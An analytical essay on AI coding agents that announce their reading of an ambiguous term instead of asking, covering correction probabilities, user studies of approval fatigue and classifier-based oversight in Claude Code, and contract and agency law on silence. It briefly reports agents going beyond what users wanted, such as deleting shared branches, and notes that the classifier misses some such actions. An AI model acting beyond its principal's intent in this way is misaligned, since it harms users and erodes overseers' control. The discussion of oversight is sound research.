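Bayes' rule shows what silence is worth to the developer's agent. Let q again be the chance that the reading is wrong, and suppose that nobody objects to a correct reading. The chance that the reading is wrong, given that nobody has objected, is

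q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

If ten of 100 readings are wrong and the developer objects to eight of those, two wrong readings remain among the 92 she didn't object to, so the chance that a reading she didn't object to is wrong falls from 10% to about 2%. If she objects to only three, seven remain among 97, and the chance is about 7%. If she never reads the notices, it stays at 10%, however long the agent waits.

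An agent about to do something irreversible shouldn't treat all of these silences alike. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, trained a system to update its confidence in what it had heard after each reply to a confirmation. It did significantly better than the fixed rules that most systems used. An agent could similarly learn how informative a particular principal's silence is. It can also check its reading of the term in other ways, such as by looking at the team's installation script.

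### From telephone calls to language models

Objections should succeed more often with text-based agents than in the telephone calls that Shin and colleagues studied, because text avoids many of the problems in those calls. If the developer types "No, production", the agent receives exactly those words, and a current language model will almost certainly understand them. It should also understand an implicit objection, such as "but the customer needs it today".

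A wrong reading may be harder to notice in text. Callers could hardly avoid hearing the confirmation question, which included the wrong station, because the conversation stopped until they answered. If an agent states its reading and keeps working, the developer can miss the message completely.

Callers also had good reason to listen for mistakes. About a third of the confirmations that Krahmer and colleagues analysed were wrong. Goldberg and colleagues report that in 78% of the American conversations, the system asked for the same information twice in a row at least once. A developer whose agent is usually right has less reason to check each notice.

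*ChatBench* (2025) provides some evidence that people correct better models less often. People answered test questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and the researchers counted how often users answered correctly when the model's last answer was wrong. Users were much more likely to do so with Llama. This could mean that they trusted GPT-4o more, that its wrong answers were more convincing, or that it failed on harder questions. Both models are old, but any of these explanations could apply to newer ones.

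If d does fall as agents improve, a better agent could do more harm. Suppose the developer's agent halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, and she relaxes and catches 30% of wrong readings instead of 80%. The average loss from using notices then rises from 13.3 to 21.7 minutes. The agent would do better to use some of its improved judgement to decide when to ask.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also gives little reason to assume that people reliably catch a model's errors. It found no evidence that participants who discussed a question with a language model answered more accurately than the model alone. If people had rejected most of the model's wrong answers and kept its right ones, they should have beaten it. Some participants did reach the right answer by probing the model or getting it to contradict itself.

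Both studies probably underestimate how well people can correct a reading of their own words. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a physics question has to judge the model's answer on its merits. The developer already knows that she meant production, so she only has to notice that the agent read her differently. Her advantage shrinks if she doesn't understand the agent's wording, or if she used a term whose technical sense she doesn't know. The patient group that asked for "significant" side effects knew what it wanted, but it might not recognise a statistical definition as a mistake.

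Users may also act less often on warnings about interpretation than on other warnings. *MUSE*, a tool for supervising data analysis by language models, warns users about possible mistakes. In its 2026 user study, the most common type of mistake, at 56%, was an unverified assumption about how the data was organised. Yet when the tool warned about the interpretation of the data or its subject matter, users revised the work only twice and queried it once. They were more likely to act on warnings that came with a concrete fix. The numbers are too small to give a rate, and some of the ignored warnings may have been about correct assumptions, but the results fit the earlier advice to offer a one-word correction.

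*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests agents with simulated users, including a type who doesn't correct an agent's wrong inference. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent relies too heavily on correction, but it doesn't show how common such users are, because the researchers chose the behaviour.

The correction rate also matters for rules about when an agent may act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should act only if, for each claim behind the act, the agent has verified it, the user has answered for it, or the agent has disclosed it while the act can still be undone. Disclosure is much weaker than the other two conditions if the user rarely objects.

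Their experiments also show that a better check helps. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a test for retail agents. When a lookup returned that customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the street, which the user knew, agents completed tasks at close to the same rate as without the second customer. Such a check lowers q, so the agent depends less on anyone noticing a mistake.

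An experiment to measure d directly for technical terms would not be hard to design. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an online experiment in which an assistant helps people with everyday decisions. One version answers at once, and the other asks clarifying questions first. The researchers generated the paragraphs used in its replies in advance, so they know which of the user's requirements each reply violates. A third version could state how it read a technical term and then carry on, with some of these statements deliberately giving a wrong reading.

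Most of the notices would have to be correct, because participants who see a mistake every time will start looking for one. If one notice in ten were wrong, 500 participants with one notice each would produce 50 wrong readings. The standard error on d would then be at most about seven percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a correction rate of 0.3 from one of 0.8. If the rate were close to the break-even point of 0.52, a much larger experiment would be needed to tell which side of it the rate falls on.

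## Why notices go unread in work with agents

The agent writes "I took 'deploy' to mean staging, not production", and the developer, who meant production, doesn't object. Perhaps she was in a meeting and never saw the message. Perhaps she saw it appear but kept typing and didn't read it. She may have read it and assumed that every new version goes to staging first. Or she may have understood that the agent had the wrong environment and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the trouble.

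The correction rate d is therefore the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the one before: that she sees the notice in time, reads it, understands how the stated reading differs from what she meant, and objects. If each is 80%, d is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. That is below 0.52, the point above which a notice is better than a question in her case. Even if she saw every notice in time, d would rise only to 0.51.

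Suppose she sees only 30% of notices in time and the other three chances are 90% each, so that d is 0.22. If better wording made her grasp the difference every time, d would rise to 0.24. If instead she saw 90% of notices in time, d would rise to 0.66. So it helps to find out where she misses notices before rewriting them.

### Notices that nobody sees

People often do something else while an agent works. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One of them scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another gave the agent an instruction, turned to something else, and came back only to inspect what it had built.

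Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

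Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users keep watch and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many wrong readings they catch. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they stop Claude to inform or correct it in about 3% of turns. To calculate the share of wrong readings that users correct, we would need to know how many turns rested on a wrong reading and how often users waited until the end of the turn to object.

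The study also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified 35% of its stops as offering a choice between approaches and 13% as clarifying a vague or incomplete request. These figures don't include notices, because a notice doesn't stop the work.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a developer who stays at her desk will often see the notice soon enough to undo a reversible action. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for over 45 minutes at their peak, and she is much more likely to leave during one of those.

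In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed the assumption. The agent had raised the matter with one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

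One remedy is to put the notice where the principal will look next. Several participants focused on the final result and opened the record of the agent's steps only if something looked wrong, so a line above the result would reach more of them than a line among the steps. If the harm would occur before the result is ready, the agent could send the notice to the developer's phone or her team's chat. None of these studies compared channels, so we can only guess how much this would raise d.

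### Notices that people see but don't read

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of attention. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and wanted, a user who studies each one will approve 97. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which commands the user should have refused.

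Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was defending its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. But carelessness seems unlikely to fully explain why about six in seven testers approved the command.

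The results also fit habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to a signal that has so far meant nothing. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands, so these figures suggest that showing people fewer messages would help but not nearly enough.

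These results don't carry over directly to notices. A permission prompt stops the work, so the user has to look at it at least long enough to click, whereas a notice can scroll past. But users also have a reason to approve prompts quickly, because clicking resumes the work. Notices don't need a click, so nobody learns to click them away. Judging whether the command in a prompt is safe also takes expertise, while a developer reading a notice only has to compare what the agent thinks she meant with what she knows she meant. So d for notices could be lower or higher than 13.6%. If it were the same, she would lose 52.5 minutes on average with notices, compared with 60 with silence and 30 with a question.

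Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't approve everything without checking it. Some may have rejected a plan because they thought of something to add, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands. Still, a reading stated in a plan probably gets more attention than one stated among permission prompts.

Many software practitioners say they check an agent's work. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how practitioners make permission decisions, 73.9% of respondents said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. This need not contradict Anthropic's experiment, because someone can approve every command while the agent works and still review the finished code carefully. But whether they see a notice depends on what they read. In *Why AI Agents Still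 Need You* (2025), developers who had worked with an agent ranked detailed explanations of code changes as its least important feature, and preferred to review the code. They could review the code carefully and still miss a notice inside such an explanation.

Anthropic's remedy is to interrupt people less. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model that allows or blocks actions) checks the riskier actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The blogger Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still lets 11% through. Fewer prompts might leave people more attention for notices, but might also give them less reason to stay at the screen. Anthropic's figures don't show which effect is larger.

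Auto mode can also catch some misread terms by itself. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block this. Its default rules also cover production deployments, so it would probably stop an agent that wrongly took "deploy" to mean production. It would be unlikely to stop an agent that wrongly took "deploy" to mean staging, because installing a program there looks harmless.

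The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent writes. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier therefore doesn't see notices and has to interpret the user's words itself. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) but hadn't mentioned overwriting the shared history.

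### Readings that look like the only one

Principals can object to a stated reading only if it conflicts with something they know or want. Suppose a manager asks an agent for the average pay at a firm where nine people earn £30,000 and the director earns £330,000. The agent replies, "I took 'average' to mean the arithmetic mean," and gives £60,000. The manager wanted to know what a typical employee earns, so he needed the median, or middle value, which is £30,000. But if he has never heard of the median, he has no reason to object. Adding "not the median" wouldn't help, because he doesn't know that word either. He could object if the agent wrote, "The director's pay doubles this figure, and everyone else earns £30,000", because he could compare that with what he wanted to know.

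Even people who know the field overlook mistakes when an interface lists assumptions. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. Each did two tasks with each of three systems. One system showed editable assumptions before the code for each step. Another showed editable assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code. The baseline, a chat system, also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit them.

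The researchers altered the data so that the AI would get every task wrong without help, and they told participants that their job was to find its mistakes. One task was to find the top-rated products by Nivea, and the AI didn't recognise that the data split Nivea into several sub-brands. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while mistakes remained. The researchers then gave 13 hints to users of the chat system, 10 to users of the whole-task system and 8 to users of the step-by-step system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

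All three systems listed assumptions, so the experiment measures what editing and layout add, not whether listing assumptions is better than hiding them. The lists also may not have covered every mistake, so we can't conclude that people read the relevant assumption and missed its meaning. But the participants were experienced analysts who had been warned, and a manager who doesn't know what a median is would probably do worse.

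Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later came closer to testing disclosure. In their second study, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge answers the agent had already produced. They caught 65% of the wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a text that cited evidence, and 39% with a flowchart. But each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

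The third study corrected this. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and four with an expanded version, which added a short summary, highlights, and a list of requirements and assumptions linked to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary record and 37 with the expanded version. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the two extra correct judgements must have come from accepting right answers.

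When they did catch a wrong answer, the list helped them do it faster, in about 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to this. If so, the assumptions may be harmless, and a notice without a tick might not mislead anyone.

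The study was too small to rule out a real benefit. The developer's main advantage over any outside checker is being able to compare an assumption with what they meant. Participants couldn't do this because they had to imagine that the questions were their own. Three disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them if they had been working to their own standards.

Long use of agents may make a term's other meanings harder to notice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who had an agent write the code for a website with people who wrote it themselves with advice from a chatbot. The agent improved accuracy on the first task but left its users with a poorer understanding of their code. Someone who doesn't know her program has two customer lists can't tell that "the customer list" is ambiguous.

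Naming the rejected meaning should help a principal who would recognise it. One participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues especially liked seeing "the other options that are possible". This shows only that the participant welcomed the contrast. To test whether it helps, researchers would have to count the mistakes people catch with and without it. They could adapt the designs of two recent studies. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) examines how well developers can identify the design decisions that a programming task leaves open. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) shows people either one possible analysis of some data or several, and measures their beliefs before and after. A similar experiment could show half the participants "staging" and the other half "staging, not production".

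A principal who doesn't know the term may need to ask about it. Two of the systems that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested let users select a piece of code and ask what it did, and 13 of the 18 participants did so at least once. One asked about `fillna` and learned that the code was replacing missing values with "Unknown", which they didn't want. The manager could likewise find out about the median by asking what else "average" might mean, but he would first have to suspect that it had another meaning.

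### Wrong readings that people let pass

In the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another participant, who had asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six and thought that was probably good enough.

The second decision may well have been right. If a missing recipe matters less than the time it takes to object, then the loss from an error found late (L) is smaller than the loss after a timely objection (r), and objecting would make things worse. The first participant had a better reason to object, because an unofficial site could have the wrong prices, but deferred to the agent.

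Success encourages this kind of deference. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. In an experiment with 36 participants, the same researchers had a coding agent produce correct code, code with a defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. A program on the wrong environment is like a hidden defect because it installs and runs without error. A developer with a slight doubt about "staging" will see nothing to strengthen it until the customer complains.

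None of these experiments varied how confident the agent sounded, so they can't separate the effect of a fluent style from that of a good record. An agent that gives its evidence and admits doubt might get more objections than one that states its reading flatly, but this would need a separate test.

Objecting also takes effort, most of it afterwards. In the editable systems that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested, changing an early assumption made the AI regenerate everything that depended on it and discard the user's later edits. Some participants therefore avoided such changes, and one worried about having to "read everything every time" after a small correction. If the developer has spent half an hour correcting the release notes and fears that "No, production" will make the agent write them again, she may prefer to leave the program on staging and move it herself later. The agent can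 reduce this fear by telling her what an objection will change and leaving the rest of the work alone.

Letting people object in one step could also help. Participants found it significantly easier to intervene with both editable systems than with the chat system, and felt more in control. One said that when they couldn't edit an assumption, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But the editable systems didn't significantly reduce the number of hints people needed, probably because an easy way to object helps people who have already noticed a mistake but does much less to help them notice it.

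An experiment could put a button labelled "Use production instead" under half of the notices and count the objections to each half. Some of the notices should be correct, because a button also makes it easier to object by mistake. The agent should check a surprising click against what else the principal has told it before moving the program.

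## When the principal becomes answerable for the reading

A notice that fails to prevent a mistake can still change who bears the loss. Contract law covers this in some detail, because two parties often agree to the same words and mean different things by them.

### Whose meaning prevails

Suppose the developer hires a freelance engineer, instead of using an AI agent, to "deploy the new version" for a fixed fee. She means production and he means staging. American courts often seek guidance from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 201, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, sets out whose meaning counts.

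The engineer's meaning prevails if the developer knew what he meant and he didn't know what she meant. It also prevails if she had reason to know his meaning and he had no reason to know hers. Her meaning prevails if the roles are reversed. If neither meaning prevails, neither person has to accept the other's, and there may be no contract.

| What happened before they agreed | Whose meaning prevails |
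|---|---|
| Neither had any sign that the other meant something different | Neither |
| He wrote "I take 'deploy' to mean staging", she read it, and he had no sign that she meant production | His |
| He wrote the same message, and she had it in her inbox but didn't open it | Probably his |
| He knew that her team always means production, and she had no sign that he meant staging | Hers |
| He knew that she meant production, and told her that he meant staging | Neither |

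The message helps the engineer by changing what the developer knew or had reason to know. But the engineer can't win by announcing a reading he knows is wrong, because that only makes each of them aware of the other's meaning.

The test is what they knew when they made the agreement, so a message the next morning comes too late. Her later behaviour can still count as evidence. Under section 202, if a contract involves repeated work and one party knowingly accepts how the other does it, courts give that acceptance great weight. If the engineer installs an update on staging every week for six months and reports it each time, a court would probably conclude that they had agreed on staging. The official comment excludes a single occasion from this rule, but her conduct on that occasion may still be evidence that she knew what he meant.

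Even long acceptance can't give a term a meaning it couldn't possibly have. In an example from the comment, several railroads agree to share another railroad's expenses on a "wheelage basis", but for years they pay according to how much of its stock they own. The payments don't make stock ownership the agreed meaning, because it has nothing to do with any possible meaning of "wheelage". Similarly, a developer who doesn't object to twenty notices hasn't made "production" mean staging.

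Section 202 also gives technical terms their technical meaning when used within their technical field. This doesn't help with "deploy", which has two technical meanings. It could hurt the patient group that asked for a drug's significant side effects, because a statistician could insist on the statistical sense. The comment allows the group to answer with evidence that it used "significant" in the everyday sense.

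### When silence counts as agreement

People can normally ignore an offer without accepting it. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, an 1862 English case, an uncle wrote to his nephew offering to buy his horse at a stated price, and said he would consider the horse his own if he heard no more. The nephew didn't reply, and the court held that there had been no sale.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) describes three exceptions in section 69 of the Restatement, under which silence can amount to acceptance. The first applies when someone takes the benefit of services she could have refused and had reason to know that the provider expected payment. The second applies when the offer allows her to accept by saying nothing and she intends to accept. The third applies when previous dealings make it reasonable to expect her to speak up if she doesn't accept.

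The nephew did intend to sell, so section 69 might have led to a different result in his case. But under that section the uncle still couldn't bind a stranger who throws the letter away. A message that ends "If I don't hear from you, I'll assume you agree" therefore doesn't by itself create a duty to reply.

Circumstances can create a duty to answer. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, which Chicago-Kent College of Law reproduces, a shopkeeper ordered meal through a wholesaler's travelling salesman, and the wholesaler didn't tell him that it had rejected the order. The salesman could have told him any week, and the wholesaler could have written or wired any day. The court treated the wholesaler's silence as acceptance. The wholesaler had sent the salesman to collect orders, so the shopkeeper could reasonably expect an answer. A developer who gives an agent an instruction has also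 started the exchange, which gives her more reason to answer than the nephew had.

A more precise rule applies to merchants. In the United States, a contract to sell goods for $500 or more is normally unenforceable against a party who hasn't signed any record of it. Section 2-201(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations, relaxes this requirement. Suppose a shop orders 100 keyboards by telephone and the supplier promptly emails a confirmation. If the shop receives the email, has reason to know what it contains, and doesn't object in a record within ten days, it can no longer use its missing signature to avoid the contract. According to the New York State Senate's *Formal Requirements; Statute of Frauds* (2025), New York required a "writing" until 3 June 2026 and has required a "record" since.

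By staying silent, the shop loses only the defence based on the missing signature, according to the official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. The supplier still has to prove that the two sides made a contract on the telephone. If the shop remembers ordering ten keyboards, it can still say so in court.

Silence has more effect under a neighbouring section, 2-207. If a merchant's confirmation contains additional terms, they normally become part of the contract unless the other merchant objects within a reasonable time. But this doesn't apply to terms that materially alter the deal. If we treated notices the same way, the principal's silence might count as agreement about the format of the release notes, but not about whether customers get untested code.

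These merchants also have ten days, and they trade for a living. A developer with a thirty-second pause is in a much weaker position, so her silence should count for less.

### When a human agent misreads an order

The freelance engineer could look after his own interests when he agreed the contract, but in law an agent acts for the principal and must try to carry out the principal's wishes. Deborah DeMott's *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) explains that human agents must interpret instructions according to what they reasonably understand the principal to want at the time they act. DeMott was the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law.

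Under section 2.02 of that Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, human agents who know what the principal means by a term must use that meaning. Otherwise they should read the term as a reasonable person in their position would, given the context and their duty to the principal. A human agent who knows that the developer's team always means production by a term can't use the dictionary meaning instead.

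In *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that fifty tons more or less didn't matter. The agents could get only about 400 tons within his price limit, so they shipped that. The merchant refused it because he had meant a single shipment of roughly the full amount, but the agents had read the order as allowing them to send the sugar in parts. The House of Lords decided for the agents. If an order can equally well be read in two ways and the agent adopts one reading in good faith, the principal can't reject the result on the ground that he meant the other, since he could have written more clearly.

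Courts elsewhere adopted the rule. *Kinnear v. Powell* (on Counsel Stack) limits it to a "permissible construction" that the agent adopts in good faith. In a North Carolina decision (on case.law), the principal had authorised an agent "to sit in and plug for us" at a meeting of creditors. The court called the phrase at least ambiguous and let the jury accept the agent's good-faith reading.

*Ireland* would protect a human agent who acted on a reasonable, good-faith reading, even without giving notice of it. The Court of Appeal qualified this in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Lord Justice Robert Goff said that anyone who relies on their own reading of an ambiguous instruction must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is plain on the face of the document, it may well be right to ask the principal first, provided there is time. Modern communications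 made asking easier than it had been for agents in Mauritius who relied on letters from Liverpool.

Section 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) makes a similar distinction. A human agent who has no notice of an ambiguity may act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, but one who should realise that the instruction is ambiguous has authority only for what the principal actually meant, except in an emergency.

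It isn't always feasible to ask the principal what a term means. The National Archives' *Fortis Bank S.A /N.V & Anor v Indian Overseas Bank* quotes an earlier judgment by Sir John Donaldson on banks that pay sellers against shipping documents. Under that judgment, a bank may interpret an ambiguous mandate in any reasonable way, partly because it has to accept or reject the documents promptly. The earlier comparison also counted delay against asking.

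Goff's qualification could discourage agents from giving notice. Suppose a human agent writes "I took 'deploy' to mean production, not staging" and immediately releases untested code. The message proves that the agent saw both meanings and didn't ask. An agent who had said nothing could claim not to have noticed the second meaning, which would be hard to disprove. If courts held the message against the first agent and believed the second, agents would learn to keep quiet. It would be better to treat the notice as one of the circumstances. Giving it may have been a reasonable way to clear up the doubt if the principal had plenty of time to object, but an agent who left her only two seconds should have asked.

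### Approving an act afterwards

If the human agent's reading was unreasonable, the principal can still become answerable by approving the act afterwards. This is called ratification, and the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes its definition as affirming an earlier act so that it has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised. If the agent's reading was reasonable under section 2.02, the agent already had authority, so there is nothing to ratify.

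DeMott explains in *Ratification* that silence alone doesn't show consent, even if the principal knows all the material facts. A court may infer consent if past dealings would lead the other side to expect a protest, or if the principal keeps the benefit of what the agent did. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, also titled *Ratification*, is stricter and requires that the principal consciously decide to approve the act with full knowledge of the events.

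One Colorado case that DeMott describes shows how specific the approval has to be. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for clients whose lawyers had cheated them. The other driver's insurer argued that by taking the fund's money, he had approved the settlement. The court found this unclear, because nothing in the fund's papers had told him that taking the money would mean approving the settlement. Similarly, if the developer writes "thanks" under a report that says only "deployed as requested", she hasn't approved the reading of "deploy".

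Legal systems differ on whether a principal's silence counts as approval of an unauthorised contract. In Germany, the other party can ask the principal whether they approve the contract, and no reply within two weeks counts as refusal. An earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of proposed common rules, treated failure to reply in time as approval, but a later version reversed this. In Belgium, a long silence can count as approval even if nobody has asked for an answer.

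The High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906) involved both ambiguity and silence. A New York paper manufacturer had appointed sales agents in Sydney on terms that "all contracts shall be submitted for approval". The agents signed a contract to supply paper, and the manufacturer didn't perform it. Chief Justice Griffith thought the clause could mean either that the agents could only pass on offers, or that they could make provisional contracts that stood unless the manufacturer rejected them.

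He relied on *Ireland* to hold that anyone who had acted on a reasonable reading should get the benefit of it. He added that if the manufacturer knew about the contract and didn't tell the customer within a reasonable time that it objected, the jury could infer approval from its silence, but did not have to. A notice in an unopened log wouldn't give the manufacturer that knowledge.

Keeping the benefit of an act doesn't always excuse the agent. Suppose a freelancer wrongly releases untested code to customers, and the developer leaves it running overnight because removing it would lose the customers' orders. DeMott notes that in the United States, approval given to avoid a greater loss in this way doesn't release the principal's claims against the agent.

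Human agents must also make reasonable efforts to tell the principal facts that they have reason to know the principal would want, or that matter to their duties, under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third). Those facts would normally include that "deploy" had two meanings and which one the agent chose. Agents who disclose this must still follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority, which section 8.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires separately.

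### Why an AI system is not an agent in law

An AI agent can't claim the protection of *Ireland*, because it isn't an agent in the legal sense. Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one will act for the other. "Person" includes companies, but a program is neither a human being nor a company. It can't owe a legal duty of loyalty or pay damages. In a comment on the definition of a person, the drafters described computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

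Strictly speaking, then, the developer is using a tool. If faulty code from the tool reaches customers, they can complain to her company, and it won't help the company that the tool stated its reading. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to distance itself from its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about refunds. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, including what the chatbot said.

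The developer's company and the vendor that supplies the agent are bound mainly by their contract, which probably limits what the vendor has to pay and won't define "deploy". If the company sued over a misreading, a court might ask whether the vendor had provided a product of the promised quality, and a clear, timely notice of the reading would be evidence that it had. The rules on human agents would at most be a useful analogy.

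Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, sometimes lets a customer undo a transaction if she made a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. The system must have given her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. If she types 100 tickets instead of 10 and a screen asks her to check the number, she loses this protection because she had a chance to correct the error.

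That rule covers the customer's mistake in dealing with somebody else's system, not the machine's misreading. Still, it suggests how lawmakers could treat notices, by putting a vendor that offers a real chance to correct a reading in a better position than one that doesn't.

### What silence entitles others to presume

The law does not settle whether the developer deserves blame. Her manager has to decide that on other grounds, and philosophers who write about silence in conversation offer some.

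Sanford Goldberg, in *Conversational Pressure* (2020), argues that when someone asserts something in a conversation and everyone can see that the others heard it, people may normally presume that those who say nothing don't reject it. Conversation is cooperative, and participants who keep their disagreement to themselves let the others continue on a false basis. The presumption fails if the silence has another good explanation, such as fear of the speaker.

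On this view, if an agent tells an attentive developer "I took 'deploy' to mean staging" and she doesn't object, everyone concerned has some right to presume that she accepts that reading. But the presumption depends on mutual awareness. If nothing shows that she saw the message, her silence could equally mean that she was away. Even a justified presumption can be wrong, as the earlier figures for silence showed.

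Saying that the principal should have objected also goes further than saying that we may presume she accepted the reading. In *The Duty to Object* (2020), Jennifer Lackey argues that people sometimes have a duty to object when they hear something they take to be false, unwarranted or harmful. Whether a particular person has to object depends partly on what others in the conversation do and on that person's social position. Lackey compares this duty to the duty to be charitable, which doesn't require everyone to give on every occasion, and suggests that the duty to object belongs primarily to groups.

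This applies to a notice in a chat shared by ten colleagues. If the team leader has already objected, nobody else needs to. An intern with a vague doubt has less of a duty to speak than a senior engineer, because the intern may find it harder to contradict the team's tools and the intern's objection may carry less weight. But when the notice goes only to the developer, she can't reasonably leave the objection to others, because she gave the instruction and nobody else knows for certain what she meant.

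Together, the legal rules and these two arguments suggest five conditions for a notice to make the principal answerable. The table gives the reason for each condition and an example in which it is not met.

| Condition | Reason | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The principal received the notice | Silence suggests acceptance only from someone who knew there was something to reject | The agent wrote it in a log that she had no reason to open |
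| She could understand it | Approval requires the material facts | "Deployed as requested" |
| It came in time | An objection has to be able to change something | The agent reported a deletion after it was complete |
| Objecting was cheap | Sending a message doesn't entitle anyone to impose a burden | A correction would have wiped out half an hour of her edits |
| She could judge the term | People can't be expected to reject a reading whose meaning they don't grasp | A manager who has never heard of the median accepted "arithmetic mean" |

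The busy developer who read that her fix had gone to staging and replied "thanks" met all five conditions, so her manager had good reason to partly blame her. If any one of them had clearly not been met, the notice would have shifted very little of the blame to her.

The conditions come in degrees, and a rule of thumb from American negligence law helps with borderline cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are careless if they skip a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size.

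With the earlier figures, reading a notice takes the developer half a minute and saves her 59 minutes on average if she objects to every error she reads about, so skipping it is careless. But if the agent misreads only one instruction in 10,000, reading a notice saves her about three and a half seconds on average, and she can reasonably skip it. The time saved equals the time spent reading when the agent misreads about one instruction in 1,200. So the more reliable an agent is, the less its vendor can blame people for ignoring its notices, unless a mistake would be much worse than a lost working day.

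### Blame without control

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator may similarly take the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

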